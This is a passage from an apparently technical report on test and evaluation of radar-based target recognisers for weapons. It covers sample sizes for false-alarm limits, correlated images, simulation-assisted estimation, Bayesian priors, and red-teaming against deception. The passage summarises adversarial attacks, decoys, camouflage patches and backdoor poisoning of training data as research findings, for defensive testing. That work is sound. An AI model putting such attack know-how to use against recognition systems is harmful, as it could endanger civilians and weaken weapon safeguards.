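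Test images of unknown objects should come from the same sensor as those of known objects. A recogniser trained for MSTAR's radar might reject civilian vehicles from ATRNet-STAR because of the images' sharper resolution, yet accept the same vehicles when its own radar recorded them. The tester should also keep some types of unknown object back from the developers, who could otherwise tune the threshold to them. Decoys that an opponent builds to resemble targets need separate tests.

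There is some evidence that narrowing the gap between synthetic and measured data also improves rejection of unknown vehicles. On SAMPLE, Inkawhich and colleagues found that their improved networks, trained only on synthetic data, were nearly 10% better than baseline methods at detecting measured images of vehicles outside the training classes. A buyer would also need to know the actual rejection rate. If a baseline rejected 60% of unknown vehicles, a network that rejected a tenth more would reject 66% and still assign the other 34% to a training class.

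## Drawing conclusions from few real measurements

A recogniser that makes no errors on 250 measured images of civilian vehicles in snow may still exceed the 1% limit on false alarms. If its true false alarm rate were 1.1%, it would make no errors in 250 independent tests about 6% of the time. Before anyone pays for the flights, the tester therefore has to work out how many measurements the limit requires.

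### How many error-free tests are enough

Suppose the true false alarm rate is *p* and the tests are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another. The recogniser passes one test with probability 1 − *p* and all *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the tester needs enough error-free tests to make (1 − *p*)ⁿ at most 0.05. For a limit of 1%, this takes at least 299 tests.

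| Limit to be shown | Tests needed with no errors | Tests needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Dividing three by the limit gives a good approximation to the middle column. A limit ten times stricter needs about ten times as many tests, which is why very low error rates are so hard to demonstrate. Checking the minimum detection rate takes far fewer tests. Detecting 29 targets without a miss is enough to show that the recogniser detects more than 90% of targets.

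If the buyer sets the 1% limit for each type of civilian vehicle, the tester needs 299 tests of each type. The same applies to each condition in the test matrix. The invented matrix in the previous section had 250 images of civilian vehicles in snow and 120 beside trees. Even with no errors, the tester could conclude only that the error rates were below about 1.2% in snow and 2.5% beside trees.

Good recognisers can also fail a minimal test. A recogniser with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 tests without an error. Allowing one error in 473 tests raises that chance to 32%. At a true error rate of 0.1%, the chances are 74% and 92%. A developer should therefore aim for an error rate well below the limit, and a buyer who wants good recognisers to pass should pay for more than the minimum number of tests.

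The tester has to choose the number of tests and permitted errors in advance. Suppose the tester plans 299 tests, sees one error, and then adds another 174 to try to pass under the one-error rule. A recogniser with a true error rate of 1% would pass this procedure about 7.6% of the time, because it gets two chances to pass.

Testers often report a margin on either side of a measured rate instead. The textbook formula for the margin fails when errors are rare, and with no errors it gives a margin of zero. Ross (2001), in *Confidence intervals for ATR performance metrics*, found that conventional methods can misstate by up to 50% the chance of missing the true rate. He put the penalty at 10% to 15% more samples for the same confidence, which is small compared with the effect of treating related images as independent.

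### Why images of one vehicle are not independent tests

The standard calculation for target detection tests assumes that detections are independent and equally probable (Kerekes, 2008). Repeated images of one vehicle violate both assumptions. If a lorry has an unusual crane behind the cab that the recogniser confuses with a launcher, the recogniser will probably misidentify that lorry from many angles. Testing on a hundred more images of it would mostly measure the effect of the crane and reveal very little about how the recogniser performs on other lorries.

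Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. If *n* images show vehicles with *m* images each, and *r* is the correlation between errors on two images of the same vehicle, the effective number of independent tests is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

When *r* is 0, every image counts as a full test. When *r* is 1, the recogniser gets either all of a vehicle's images right or all of them wrong, so the effective number of tests is the number of vehicles.

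The standard MSTAR test has 3,203 images of 14 vehicles, or about 229 per vehicle. The table applies the formula to the 87% accuracy that Camus and colleagues reached with synthetic training images. The values of *r* are illustrative assumptions.

| Assumed *r* | Effective number of tests | 95% margin around 87% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,203 | 1.2 points |
| 0.1 | about 135 | about 6 points |
| 0.5 | about 28 | about 12 points |

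The margin of 1.2 points is roughly right for a claim about new images of the same 14 vehicles on the same field, but the wider margins are more realistic for a claim about other vehicles. The wider margins matter less when comparing two recognisers tested on the same images, because both results depend on the same mix of easy and difficult vehicles, so some of the chance variation cancels out.

A tester can hardly estimate *r* from MSTAR. With a single lorry, the tester cannot tell whether the errors come from lorries in general or from something peculiar to that one. Estimating *r* requires several vehicles of the same type, with the errors recorded separately for each.

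The running example has 800 measured images of civilian vehicles in the baseline condition. How much evidence they provide depends on how many different vehicles they show.

| Vehicles | Images of each | Effective tests if *r* = 0.1 | Effective tests if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 276 | 76 |
| 160 | 5 | 571 | 267 |
| 800 | 1 | 800 | 800 |

With 40 vehicles, even a perfect score would not show a rate below 1% under either assumption. Taking more images of them might not help, because the effective number of tests cannot exceed the number of vehicles divided by *r*. If *r* is 0.5, the tester needs at least 150 vehicles to reach 299 effective tests, however many images the radar takes of each.

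Using the effective number in the zero-error rule is only an approximation. The formula for that number assumes that any two images of a vehicle are equally correlated, but views one degree apart surely resemble each other more than views from opposite sides. The formula also describes the spread of an average, not the chance of seeing no errors. A more cautious tester can treat each vehicle as one test, which fails if the recogniser calls any image of that vehicle a target. If 299 independently chosen vehicles all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such vehicles cause false alarms from the recorded views, and therefore that the rate per image is also below 1%.

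The "independently chosen" condition is hard to meet. Three hundred lorries from one army depot may share a manufacturer, paint and fittings, and if the radar records them all on one afternoon, a fault in the radar that day would affect every image. The formula applies to sites and collection days as well as vehicles.

### Using simulation to sharpen a real estimate

Real tests are so expensive that buyers will ask whether simulated tests can supplement them. The two sets of results should not simply be added together, because a recogniser usually makes different errors on synthetic images than on real ones. Statisticians have developed methods that instead use the simulated results to adjust an estimate based on the real ones.

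Suppose the tester has 100 measured images chosen at random and simulates a counterpart of each, with the same vehicle, angle and surroundings. The recogniser correctly identifies 84% of the measured images, 93% of their counterparts, and 90% of 10,000 other synthetic images covering the same mix of vehicles and conditions. The 100 cases were therefore slightly easier than average, at least in simulation, so 84% is probably a little too high as an estimate of accuracy on real images.

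Prediction-powered inference takes the score on the large synthetic test and subtracts the gap observed in the pairs, which gives 90 − (93 − 84) = 81%. The method of control variates takes the measured score of 84% and subtracts a fraction of the 3 points by which the sample was too easy. That fraction depends on the correlation between the paired scores. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 0.7 in this example, and the estimate is almost 82%.

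Both methods can correct for a simulator that is too easy by the same amount everywhere, because they use pairs of measured and simulated images to calculate the difference and remove it. This correction requires measured images, so neither method can provide an error rate for a vehicle that nobody has recorded.

The benefit is a smaller variance, which measures how much the estimate would scatter if the tester repeated the whole exercise with new samples. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give the formula for control variates. With *n* pairs, *k* additional simulated tests and a correlation of *c* between the paired scores, the best choice of fraction multiplies the variance by

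1 − *c*² × *k* / (*k* + *n*).

With ample simulation, this factor approaches 1 − *c*². At a correlation of *c* = 0.7, the factor is 0.51, so 100 real tests are worth about 196 without simulation. At 0.3, it is 0.91, and they are worth about 110. More simulation eventually adds almost nothing. At a correlation of 0.7, the first 1,000 simulated tests make the 100 real tests worth about 180, and an unlimited number would add only another 16.

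### Results from robots and vehicles

Engineers have tried these methods mainly on driverless cars and robots. Luo and colleagues (2025) estimated how close a self-driving car came to other vehicles at junctions, and how accurately a four-legged robot kept to a commanded speed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) used prediction-powered inference to score a robot arm that picked up objects and put them down.

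| Study | Task | Real tests | Correlation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | car at junctions | 138 | 0.995 | as precise as 807 real tests |
| Luo and colleagues | four-legged robot | 200 | 0.07 | almost none |
| Badithela and colleagues | arm, trained on one object | 60 | 0.72 | over 25% of real trials saved |
| Badithela and colleagues | arm, general-purpose model | 60 | 0.59 | over 20% saved |
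| Badithela and colleagues | same model, easier positions | 60 | −0.05 | none |

A radar tester should not expect a result as strong as the car's. The simulator rebuilt each scene from the recording of the real drive, so the real and simulated scores in each pair were almost identical. The scores were also distances, which carry more information than a right or wrong answer.

A recogniser's error rates limit how strongly its results on synthetic and measured images can correlate. Camus and colleagues obtained scores of about 94% on synthetic counterparts of the MSTAR images and 87% on the measured ones. With those scores, the correlation could not exceed about 0.68, even if every image that misled a recogniser in synthetic form also misled it in measured form. At that limit, 100 real tests supplemented by synthetic ones would be as informative as at most 184 real tests alone. The true correlation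 is probably much lower, since the errors are unlikely to match that closely.

The formula can also overstate how many real trials simulation saves. With a correlation of 0.72 and 700 extra simulations, it suggests that Badithela and colleagues could have saved nearly half of their real trials. They saved a little over a quarter, partly because they used a method whose confidence intervals remain valid for small samples. Control-variate intervals lack this guarantee, so the team did not use them for its robot trials. In a check that used one simulator in place of reality, those intervals contained the true score less often as the number of simulated tests grew. An interval that is too narrow is dangerous here because it could let a recogniser pass on insufficient evidence.

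A tester can try to raise a poor correlation by training a small model to predict the real score from the simulated one. For the four-legged robot, this raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62. Luo and colleagues calculate that the robot would otherwise have needed 38% more real tests, but that figure excludes the 50 real tests used to train the model. With those included, the estimate's variance was only about 6% lower than that of a simple average of all 200 real results.

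Pairing is sometimes impossible, for instance when nobody recorded exactly how the vehicles in an old test were parked. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict scores from whatever related data exist, including tests of earlier versions of the software. In one experiment they had 200 results for a new driving program and 1,000 for each of five earlier versions, and they reduced the variance of their estimate by 38.4%, which would make 200 tests worth about 325. However, the "real" scores in that experiment came from a detailed simulator, so the figure does not show how well the method handles the differences between simulation and reality. When they used tests from the United States to help estimate a program's errors on recordings from Germany, the variance fell by 15% to 20%.

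*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses prediction-powered inference to combine real and simulated trials of robot arms. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) approaches the same problem through the mathematics of betting. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) is more useful for planning a study because it uses the expected correlation to calculate how many real measurements the study needs.

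### What the correction assumes

The measured images and the additional synthetic ones must both represent the mix of vehicles and conditions the weapon will encounter. If the additional synthetic images contain fewer lorries beside trees than the measured ones, the calculation will wrongly correct for that difference as if it were due to chance. In X4Val, the network can learn from unrepresentative data, but every sample in the final estimate has to come from the conditions of use.

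The tester also has to estimate the correlation from the same few real tests, and error in that estimate can outweigh the benefit of using the simulator. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out when this happens for a version of prediction-powered inference that adjusts its weight to the data. If the scores follow a bell curve and simulation is unlimited, the method improves on using the real tests alone only when the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is about 0.10 with 100 real tests and about 0.24 with 20.

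Mani and colleagues also found that using the same real tests to choose the weight and calculate the margin tends to make the margin too narrow. To avoid this, testers can split the real tests in half, choose the weight on one half and apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. This raises the threshold to about 0.14 for 100 tests and 0.35 for 20. So whether a correction is worthwhile depends on a belief about the simulator that the tester needs to hold and defend before seeing the results.

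### Why rare errors gain little

The 1% limit concerns rare errors, and for these the simulator has to predict which particular vehicles will cause a false alarm. Iyanda and Arief (2026), in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*, analysed the equivalent problem for overloads in electricity networks. As the event becomes rarer, they show, the variance is multiplied by a factor that approaches

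1 − recall × precision,

provided that precision does not fall towards zero. Applied to the recogniser, recall is the share of real false alarms that also occur on the synthetic counterpart. Precision is the share of synthetic false alarms that also occur on the measured image. If both are 30%, the variance falls by only 9%. To make each real test worth two, both would have to be about 71%.

Precision is the harder of the two to achieve. Suppose the simulator reproduces half of the real false alarms and also produces a false alarm for 2% of the vehicles that cause none in reality. If the real false alarm rate is 10%, the exact version of the formula gives a variance reduction of about 33%. The reduction falls to about 9% at a real rate of 1%, and to about 1% at a rate of 0.1%, because a growing share of the simulator's false alarms have no real counterpart.

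Iyanda and Arief did better in their own experiments, where a learned predictor removed about 60% of the variance even for very rare overloads. But they could run their grid simulator as often as needed to produce overloads for the predictor to learn from. A weapon tester would need false alarms on real data, and a good recogniser produces few of them.

The correction cannot be used when the real test produces no errors. If the recogniser has called no measured civilian vehicle a target, the real results do not vary, so their correlation with the simulated results is undefined. Simulation therefore does not reduce the 299 tests needed for the 1% limit. It can be more useful for estimating the detection rate, where misses are common enough to compare real and simulated results.

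### Choosing what to measure next

If the budget allows one more flight, imaging new vehicles is usually more useful than collecting more images of the same ones. If *r* is 0.5 for the 40 civilian vehicles with 20 images each, doubling the images per vehicle raises the effective number of tests from 76 to 78, while doubling the number of vehicles raises it to 152.

Simulation can help choose the conditions for the flight. Badithela and colleagues suggest concentrating real trials where simulation and reality differ most, and Luo and colleagues propose using X4Val's predictor to find the most informative cases. Neither group tested this in those papers, but it makes sense for a recogniser. If earlier simulated and real results agreed well over open ground but poorly beside trees, another flight over open ground would add little information.

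Measurements chosen this way are not a fair sample, so the tester has to reweight the results. Suppose half of the tests take place beside trees, where the false alarm rate is 3%, and half in the open, where it is 0.4%. The plain average is 1.7%. If only a tenth of the civilian vehicles the weapon meets will be beside trees, the weighted rate is 0.66%, which is within the limit. The report should also give the 3% rate, because people parked beside trees would face it. Luo and colleagues warn that their 2025 method estimates averages and may miss conditions in which a system is unsafe.

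### Prior beliefs and how they can be abused

Bayesian statistics is another way to make do with fewer tests. The tester begins with a prior, an estimate of how likely each possible error rate is, and updates it with the test results. This gives a probability for the error rate itself, such as a 95% chance that the false alarm rate is below 1%.

With a prior that treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the tester needs 298 error-free tests to reach that conclusion, one fewer than before. A more optimistic prior reduces the number. One convenient family of priors has the same effect as a stated number of earlier error-free tests. With a prior equivalent to 200 such tests, the tester needs only 99 new ones, and with a prior equivalent to 299, the recogniser passes without being tested.

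A prior can be legitimate when it rests on real evidence. If an earlier version passed 400 tests on measured images and the developer then changed one small component, the tester should use those results but count them as fewer than 400 tests. A prior based on simulation can outweigh any flight results, because a developer could produce 10,000 error-free synthetic tests in minutes and count each as a real test. A prior can also look rigorous when it is based on the developer's confidence in its own product.

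The requirement in the running example guards against this by limiting how often the test design may pass a bad recogniser. With the prior worth 200 tests, a recogniser whose true rate is just above 1% would pass the 99 new tests about 37% of the time, far above the permitted 5%. A tester who uses a prior should therefore also calculate how often a bad recogniser would pass, have someone other than the developer set the prior before the test, and report the result under a neutral prior alongside the main result.

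### Dividing measured data between training and testing

A vehicle used for training cannot also be used for testing. Synthetic images ease this conflict if they reduce the number of measured images needed for training. In *Improving SAR ATR using synthetic data via transfer learning*, Raeker, Hill and colleagues trained networks on 14,400 synthetic images of the ten MSTAR vehicle classes, then on varying amounts of measured data. They report that this cut the measured data needed for a given accuracy by over 50%. For example, a network trained on the synthetic images and 10% of the measured training set did as well as one trained on 20% of the measured set alone.

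Another of their experiments used five classes and the public SAMPLE images. Training on synthetic images alone gave 64.4% accuracy on measured MSTAR images, training on about 45 measured images alone gave 77.2%, and training on both gave 90.6%. However, the synthetic images have to show the right vehicles. When Raeker and colleagues used synthetic images of five classes and measured images of five others, accuracy improved only slightly.

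The saving may be smaller outside MSTAR. Its training and test images show the same vehicles, so even a few measured images provide a lot of information about the test images. In the ten-class experiment, the synthetic images also matched the test images' 15° viewing angle, while the measured training images were taken at 17°. These results don't show how much measured data synthetic images would save when the test vehicles are new.

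The tester could still benefit greatly. Suppose an army has recorded 400 civilian vehicles and the developer needs 200 of them for training. If each of the other 200 counts as one test and none causes a false alarm, the result would show only that the false alarm rate is below 1.5%. If synthetic images halve the developer's need to 100, the test can use 300 vehicles, just enough for the 1% limit, provided the programme reserves the extra 100 from the start.

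Cross-validation lets the developer use every vehicle for both training and testing. The developer divides the vehicles into, say, five groups, trains five recognisers that each leave out a different group, and tests each recogniser on the group left out of its training. But the results belong to five different recognisers, none of which is the one the buyer will receive, and the developer sees all the test images along the way. Cross-validation is a good way to compare training methods during development, but the final test still needs vehicles that no version of the recogniser has trained on.

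## Testing against an opponent who tries to deceive the sensor

The calculations in the previous section assume that the test vehicles are a fair sample of those the weapon will meet. An opponent who expects the weapon can make that assumption false. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to paint and equip a launcher, and only one of them causes the recogniser to misclassify it as a lorry. A tester who tries 299 at random has about a 74% chance of seeing no errors, and may report with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the variants are misclassified. The report would be correct, but an opponent who found the one misclassified variant would use it on every launcher.

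An opponent looks for the recogniser's worst case, and average performance over many scenes puts no limit on how bad that is. An average is more informative for ordinary domain shift such as snow, which falls without regard to the recogniser's weaknesses. In *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) added random noise to measured radar images, and eleven recognisers mislabelled fewer than 0.2% of them on average. When they instead used full knowledge of one network to calculate equally small changes, that network mislabelled 99.6%.

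### What an opponent can change

| Measure | What happens | Error the opponent wants |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | less of a target's signature reaches the sensor | a missed target |
| Decoy | a harmless object produces a signature like a target's | an attack on the wrong object |
| Altered appearance | an object stays in view but its signature changes | either |
| Interference | the sensor's recording is degraded or falsified | either |

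Most of these measures are older than learned recognition. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies displayed dummy landing craft in England to mislead German observers about where they would invade. Those dummies had to fool people looking at photographs. A decoy that fools a person may not fool a radar, and vice versa, so the tester has to record decoys with the weapon's own sensor.

An opponent may also tamper with the training data. A US National Academies report on testing Air Force AI describes backdoor attacks, in which someone alters training images so that a chosen trigger later misleads the recogniser. Ordinary tests will not reveal a backdoor, because the recogniser behaves normally until the trigger appears. Developers who download 3D models from the internet should therefore record the source of each model and check the model itself, although an attacker would probably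 find it harder to plant a backdoor through the models than through the image files.

### Digital changes and physical ones

A digital attack alters the pixel values in a stored image. Researchers favour these attacks because they can run thousands of them with little computation. To use one against a weapon, an opponent would need access to the data between the sensor and the recogniser. A physical attack changes the scene instead, and the change has to keep working across different distances, viewing angles and weather, and after the sensor has processed the image.

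Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared digital and physical tests of printed patterns meant to hide cars from an overhead camera. They designed the patterns on a computer, with full knowledge of the detector, and tried three placements. In the digital tests, the best placement reduced the detector's confidence that a vehicle was present by 85.5% on average. A different placement worked best outdoors, so a tester who relied on the digital results would have built the wrong one. Simulating weather while designing the patterns did not reliably make them more effective.

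The opponent therefore has a simulation gap too. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) notes that camouflage designed in a simulator may be hard to transfer to real vehicles. This gives the defender some protection, but not for long if the opponent can photograph its own vehicles from the air and correct the design.

For radar, the physical evidence is much thinner. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, report that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on SAR recognition, and that all evaluations, including their own, rest on simulation. Many papers still call their attacks "physical" because the attacks involve only changes that someone could in principle make to the scene. A tester who sees that word in a radar paper should check whether anyone tried the attack against a real airborne radar.

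### The 2024 study of attacks prepared on synthetic data

Most earlier studies of attacks on radar recognition assumed that the attacker had either the recogniser or the measured images used to train it. Peng and colleagues, at the Chinese university that produced ATRNet-STAR, considered this unrealistic because armies guard both, so they asked what an opponent could do with synthetic images alone.

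The researchers attacked the eleven recognisers, which had been trained on the 1,345 measured images in SAMPLE. They trained a stand-in network on the paired synthetic images, calculated a small change to each synthetic image that would mislead the stand-in, and added that change to the matching measured image. No pixel could change by more than about 6% of the full brightness range. The researchers also developed a way to strengthen the stand-in without measured data.

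The table shows how often the recognisers gave a wrong answer. The last column leaves out cases where the stand-in and the recogniser were the same network.

| Stand-in network | Synthetic data only | Synthetic data, strengthened | Measured data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 25.0% | 47.4% | 51.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 17.6% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 39.0% | 52.7% | 53.4% |

Keeping the measured data secret roughly halved the success of the ResNet-18 attack, but most of that protection disappeared once the researchers strengthened the stand-in. A buyer therefore cannot rely on secrecy as a defence, although it still has some value. With a more powerful method of calculating the changes, the three figures for ResNet-18 were 42.5%, 56.2% and 78.7%, so an opponent with measured data kept a clear advantage.

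The figures don't predict what would happen in the field. Peng and colleagues tested each recogniser on its own training images, so they did not measure how attacks affect new images. They also applied each change to a measured image that matched its synthetic partner in viewing angle and position, and an opponent could hardly arrange that match for a passing aircraft. When the stand-in and the recognisers were trained on different random subsets of the data, the attacks succeeded less often.

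SAMPLE's closely matched 3D models are less of a problem here than in the earlier benchmarks, because an opponent hiding its own launchers can measure them in detail and build equally accurate models.

The researchers also tried a version closer to a physical attack, which added a few artificial reflecting points to each image. In a test on only 100 images, it misled four recognisers 26% of the time on average, and a strengthened version raised this to 35%. The researchers again calculated the effect and did not put reflectors on a real vehicle.

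Later work has simulated more capable attackers under somewhat more realistic assumptions. Earlier reflector designs assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing direction. Lemeire and colleagues dropped that assumption and still misled one network 69.1% of the time in simulation, though with full knowledge of the network. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) tested five standard digital attacks, again with full knowledge, on eight networks trained on MSTAR. Average success ranged from about 70% to 73%, compared with 99.6% in the 2024 study. That study used different data and networks, and a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test set-up.

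None of these studies attacked a recogniser trained only on synthetic images. Such a recogniser may be more vulnerable. In the 2024 study, an attacker did better with data resembling the recogniser's training data, and an opponent can buy a simulator and download 3D models more easily than it can steal a foreign army's radar recordings. A tester should therefore include an attack prepared with a similar simulator and not assume that the figures above are an upper limit.

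### Specifying the threat

A claim that a recogniser "resists deception" can't be tested until someone states which opponent it resists. Woo and Lee describe their opponent by goal, knowledge and capability. A weapon test also needs to specify the opponent's budget, because an opponent with unlimited time and money could build a perfect replica of a launcher. The entries below are for the running example and only illustrative.

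| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | hide launchers; separately, make the weapon attack something harmless |
| Knowledge | the radar's frequency and likely viewing angles in one round; the complete recogniser in another |
| What the opponent can alter | vehicles and the ground around them, but not the developer's computers |
| Budget | two days of work by a vehicle's crew, with a cost limit per vehicle |
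| Sensors to deceive | every sensor the weapon uses to choose a target |

The buyer should set these entries with advice from intelligence staff, since the developer would benefit from a weak opponent. The round with complete knowledge is worth running because enemies can recover weapons that fail to explode, and the investigators of the Zaporizhzhia strike reported finding readable files. Comparing the two rounds also shows how much of the recogniser's resistance depends on secrecy.

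Cost matters especially for decoys. If a decoy costs $2,000 and the weapon $50,000, an opponent can set out ten decoys for $20,000. Even if the weapon attacks only one of them, the opponent has spent less than the buyer has lost. A buyer should do this calculation before setting a limit for decoys.

### Who plays the opponent

The developer's engineers know the recogniser best, but they have a reason not to break it, so the usual solution is a red team, a separate group that plays the opponent. The most prominent public programme to build one for military AI is SABER, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA's call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes a 24-month programme with two exercises. In one, a red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle. In the other, it tries to make autonomous drones fail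 at missions such as reconnaissance or strike.

Contractors build the tools, other teams supply the vehicles and drones, and a government red team carries out the attacks. The red team gets no passwords or network weights in advance and has to obtain whatever it needs. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the organisers will vary how much information they provide, to learn how much difference access makes, and that the red team must consider several sensors.

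The attacks can go beyond the scene in front of the sensor. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testing had been "overly focused on the model", and listed the surroundings, sensors and data links as further weak points. This suggests that a weapon test should attack the whole chain from sensor to decision, since an attack that fails against the recogniser alone may succeed against the detector that feeds it.

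The government team also plans the exercises and evaluates the results. A weapon buyer would do better to have someone else evaluate them, because a red team that judges its own work can exaggerate its success as easily as a developer can hide a failure. Bastian (2025) acknowledged in his slides for bidders that no defence organisation had proper guidelines for certifying such teams. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports a $3.9 million SABER contract, but no exercise results appear to be public yet.

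DARPA argues that earlier research, done with easy access and under controlled conditions, gives only an upper bound on how well attacks work in practice. That is reasonable for any particular attack, which will usually do worse in rain and glare than in a laboratory, but not for attacks in general, because someone may develop a better one. Peng and colleagues nearly doubled the success of one attack against the same recognisers by improving the stand-in.

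### Scoring both harms

SABER scores the red team with a single number,

1 / (*aP* + *bT* + *cC*).

*P* is the system's performance under attack as a fraction of its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack as fractions of a maximum, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to one. A higher score means a more effective red team. With equal weights, an attack that halves performance using 30% of the maximum time and 20% of the maximum cost scores 3. An attack that takes no time, costs nothing and has no effect also scores 3. DARPA intends the formula to show trade-offs, but a weapon buyer should look at the three quantities separately.

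In the drone exercise, *P* depends on how many missions succeed. A drone that attacks a civilian lorry presumably counts the same as one that finds nothing, although only the first harms a bystander. The research papers have a similar weakness. Peng and colleagues count any wrong label as a success for the attacker, even when one type of tank is mistaken for another. Woo and Lee study only vehicles that the detector overlooks.

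A weapon test needs at least three separate results:

- **Missed targets.** The tester records the same launchers from the same angles with and without the deception, and reports both detection rates.
- **Attacks on decoys.** These waste a weapon, and they endanger people if the opponent puts decoys beside houses. The tester should therefore report them separately from false alarms on ordinary civilian vehicles.
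- **Attacks on civilian vehicles.** The red team tries to make the recogniser call a civilian vehicle a target, by changing the vehicle or what stands near it.

An opponent might cause the last of these deliberately, to discredit the attacker, or by accident. Hiding a launcher can also endanger civilians indirectly, because a weapon that ranks the objects it finds, as Scaleout's drone does, may move to the next object on its list when the best target disappears. The tester should therefore continue each trial until it is clear which object the weapon would have attacked.

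Rejecting objects that look unfamiliar makes deception less likely to cause an attack on a civilian vehicle, but it also lets the opponent hide a launcher by making it look odd. The buyer has to decide how many missed launchers to accept in return for protecting civilian vehicles.

### When to stop

Each SABER exercise lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. DARPA expects the red team's score to rise by 40% over that period, so the first experiment is likely to understate what the team can do. Because a red team can always ask for more time, a weapon tester should likewise fix the time and number of attempts in advance and record the best result at each stage. If the attacks are still improving on the last day, the tester has not found the worst case and should report that.

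If a red team tries 299 deceptions and none works, the tester can claim only that this team, with its knowledge and budget, found no deception that worked. This does not show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of deceptions would work, because the team did not draw its attempts at random from everything an opponent might try.

A team that tries many deceptions will find some that seem to work by luck. Suppose it tests 50 changes to civilian vehicles, each on 100 vehicles, and none of the changes has any effect. If the ordinary false alarm rate is 1%, there is about a 60% chance that at least one change will produce four or more false alarms. The tester should therefore repeat the most promising deceptions on new vehicles. Because each deception is chosen before this second test, the usual confidence limits apply to its success rate.

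### Testing the defences

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates misleading images during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on radar recognition, calls it particularly effective, but notes that it often needs a larger network, which takes more computing. That can be a problem on a small drone, which has only milliseconds to process each frame. Making a network more resistant to attack also often lowers its ordinary accuracy, so the tester has to repeat the benchmark and the test matrix after the developer adds the defence.

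*ARMOR* defines robustness as accuracy against one standard digital attack with a fixed limit on the size of the changes. This definition makes networks easy to compare, but it is too narrow to serve as a requirement. In the 2024 study, another attack with the same limit succeeded far more often against the same recognisers. A network trained to resist one kind of digital change may also be no better at resisting a decoy.

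Another approach is to train on varied real images. ExecutiveGov reports that the US Army trains its target recognition software on imagery from a range of environments so that it can spot hidden or camouflaged targets. An operational unit has tried the software, and the Army plans a live flight test in Arizona. The article mentions no test against a team that knows the software and tries to fool it. Without such a test, the Army could learn how well the software handles existing camouflage, but not how well it handles camouflage designed to fool it.

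Someone who knows how the defence works has to test it, because a defence can stop existing attacks without removing the weakness. Suppose a developer smooths every image before it reaches the recogniser. Attacks calculated for unsmoothed images may fail, and the defence will look excellent. An opponent who knows about the smoothing can allow for it in the next attack. The red team should therefore receive the design of the defence and enough time to adapt to it. If the defence works only against a team that has not seen the design, the buyer should expect it to work only until an opponent recovers a working weapon.

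Using several sensors can make deception harder, but how much depends on the rule that combines them. If the weapon attacks only when both radar and camera report a target, an opponent can hide a launcher by fooling either one. If one report is enough, a decoy has to fool only one sensor. The tester also cannot estimate how often a decoy would fool both sensors by multiplying the success rates of separate deceptions. If each deception fools its sensor half the time, multiplying gives a quarter, but the opponent will design a decoy for both sensors together, so the tester has to try that decoy against both.

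## From test results to a decision to field the weapon

Suppose the ten-class recogniser has passed its tests. It raised no false alarm on 299 independently chosen civilian vehicles in dry, open country, and the red team ran out of time without breaking it. In most of those tests, testers gave the recogniser an image and recorded its answer. A weapon has to capture its own images in flight, reach one answer from many looks at the same vehicle, and act on that answer, with possible errors at each step.

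### What the recogniser's score leaves out

Engineers often have to shrink a network to run it on a small onboard computer, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. The smaller version may give different answers, so the Department of Defense's 2024 manual on operational testing has testers consider the effects of this conversion. One method in the manual is differential testing, which runs similar programs on the same inputs and treats disagreements as possible faults. If the original and shrunken networks disagree on 0.4% of civilian vehicle images, their false alarm rates on that set can differ by at most 0.4 percentage points. That could still raise the rate from 0.8% to 1.2%, above the 1% limit. Testers can avoid the problem by running the final measured test on the weapon's own computer.

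Tracking software links successive images of the same vehicle, and a developer may claim that this makes errors very rare. Suppose the recogniser mistakes civilian vehicles for targets in 1% of images, and the weapon attacks only when it classifies a vehicle as a target in at least three images out of five. If errors in the five images were independent, the weapon would attack about one civilian vehicle in 100,000. Now suppose that all the errors come from 2% of the vehicles, each of which resembles a launcher in half of its images. The error rate per image is still 1%, but the weapon attacks one civilian vehicle in 100. To find out which case is closer to the truth, the tester has to run whole passes over many different vehicles and score the weapon's final decision for each.

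Tracking also adds error. If a lorry overtakes a launcher, the tracker may attach the launcher's label to the lorry, and the weapon will then attack the lorry even though the recogniser classified both vehicles correctly.

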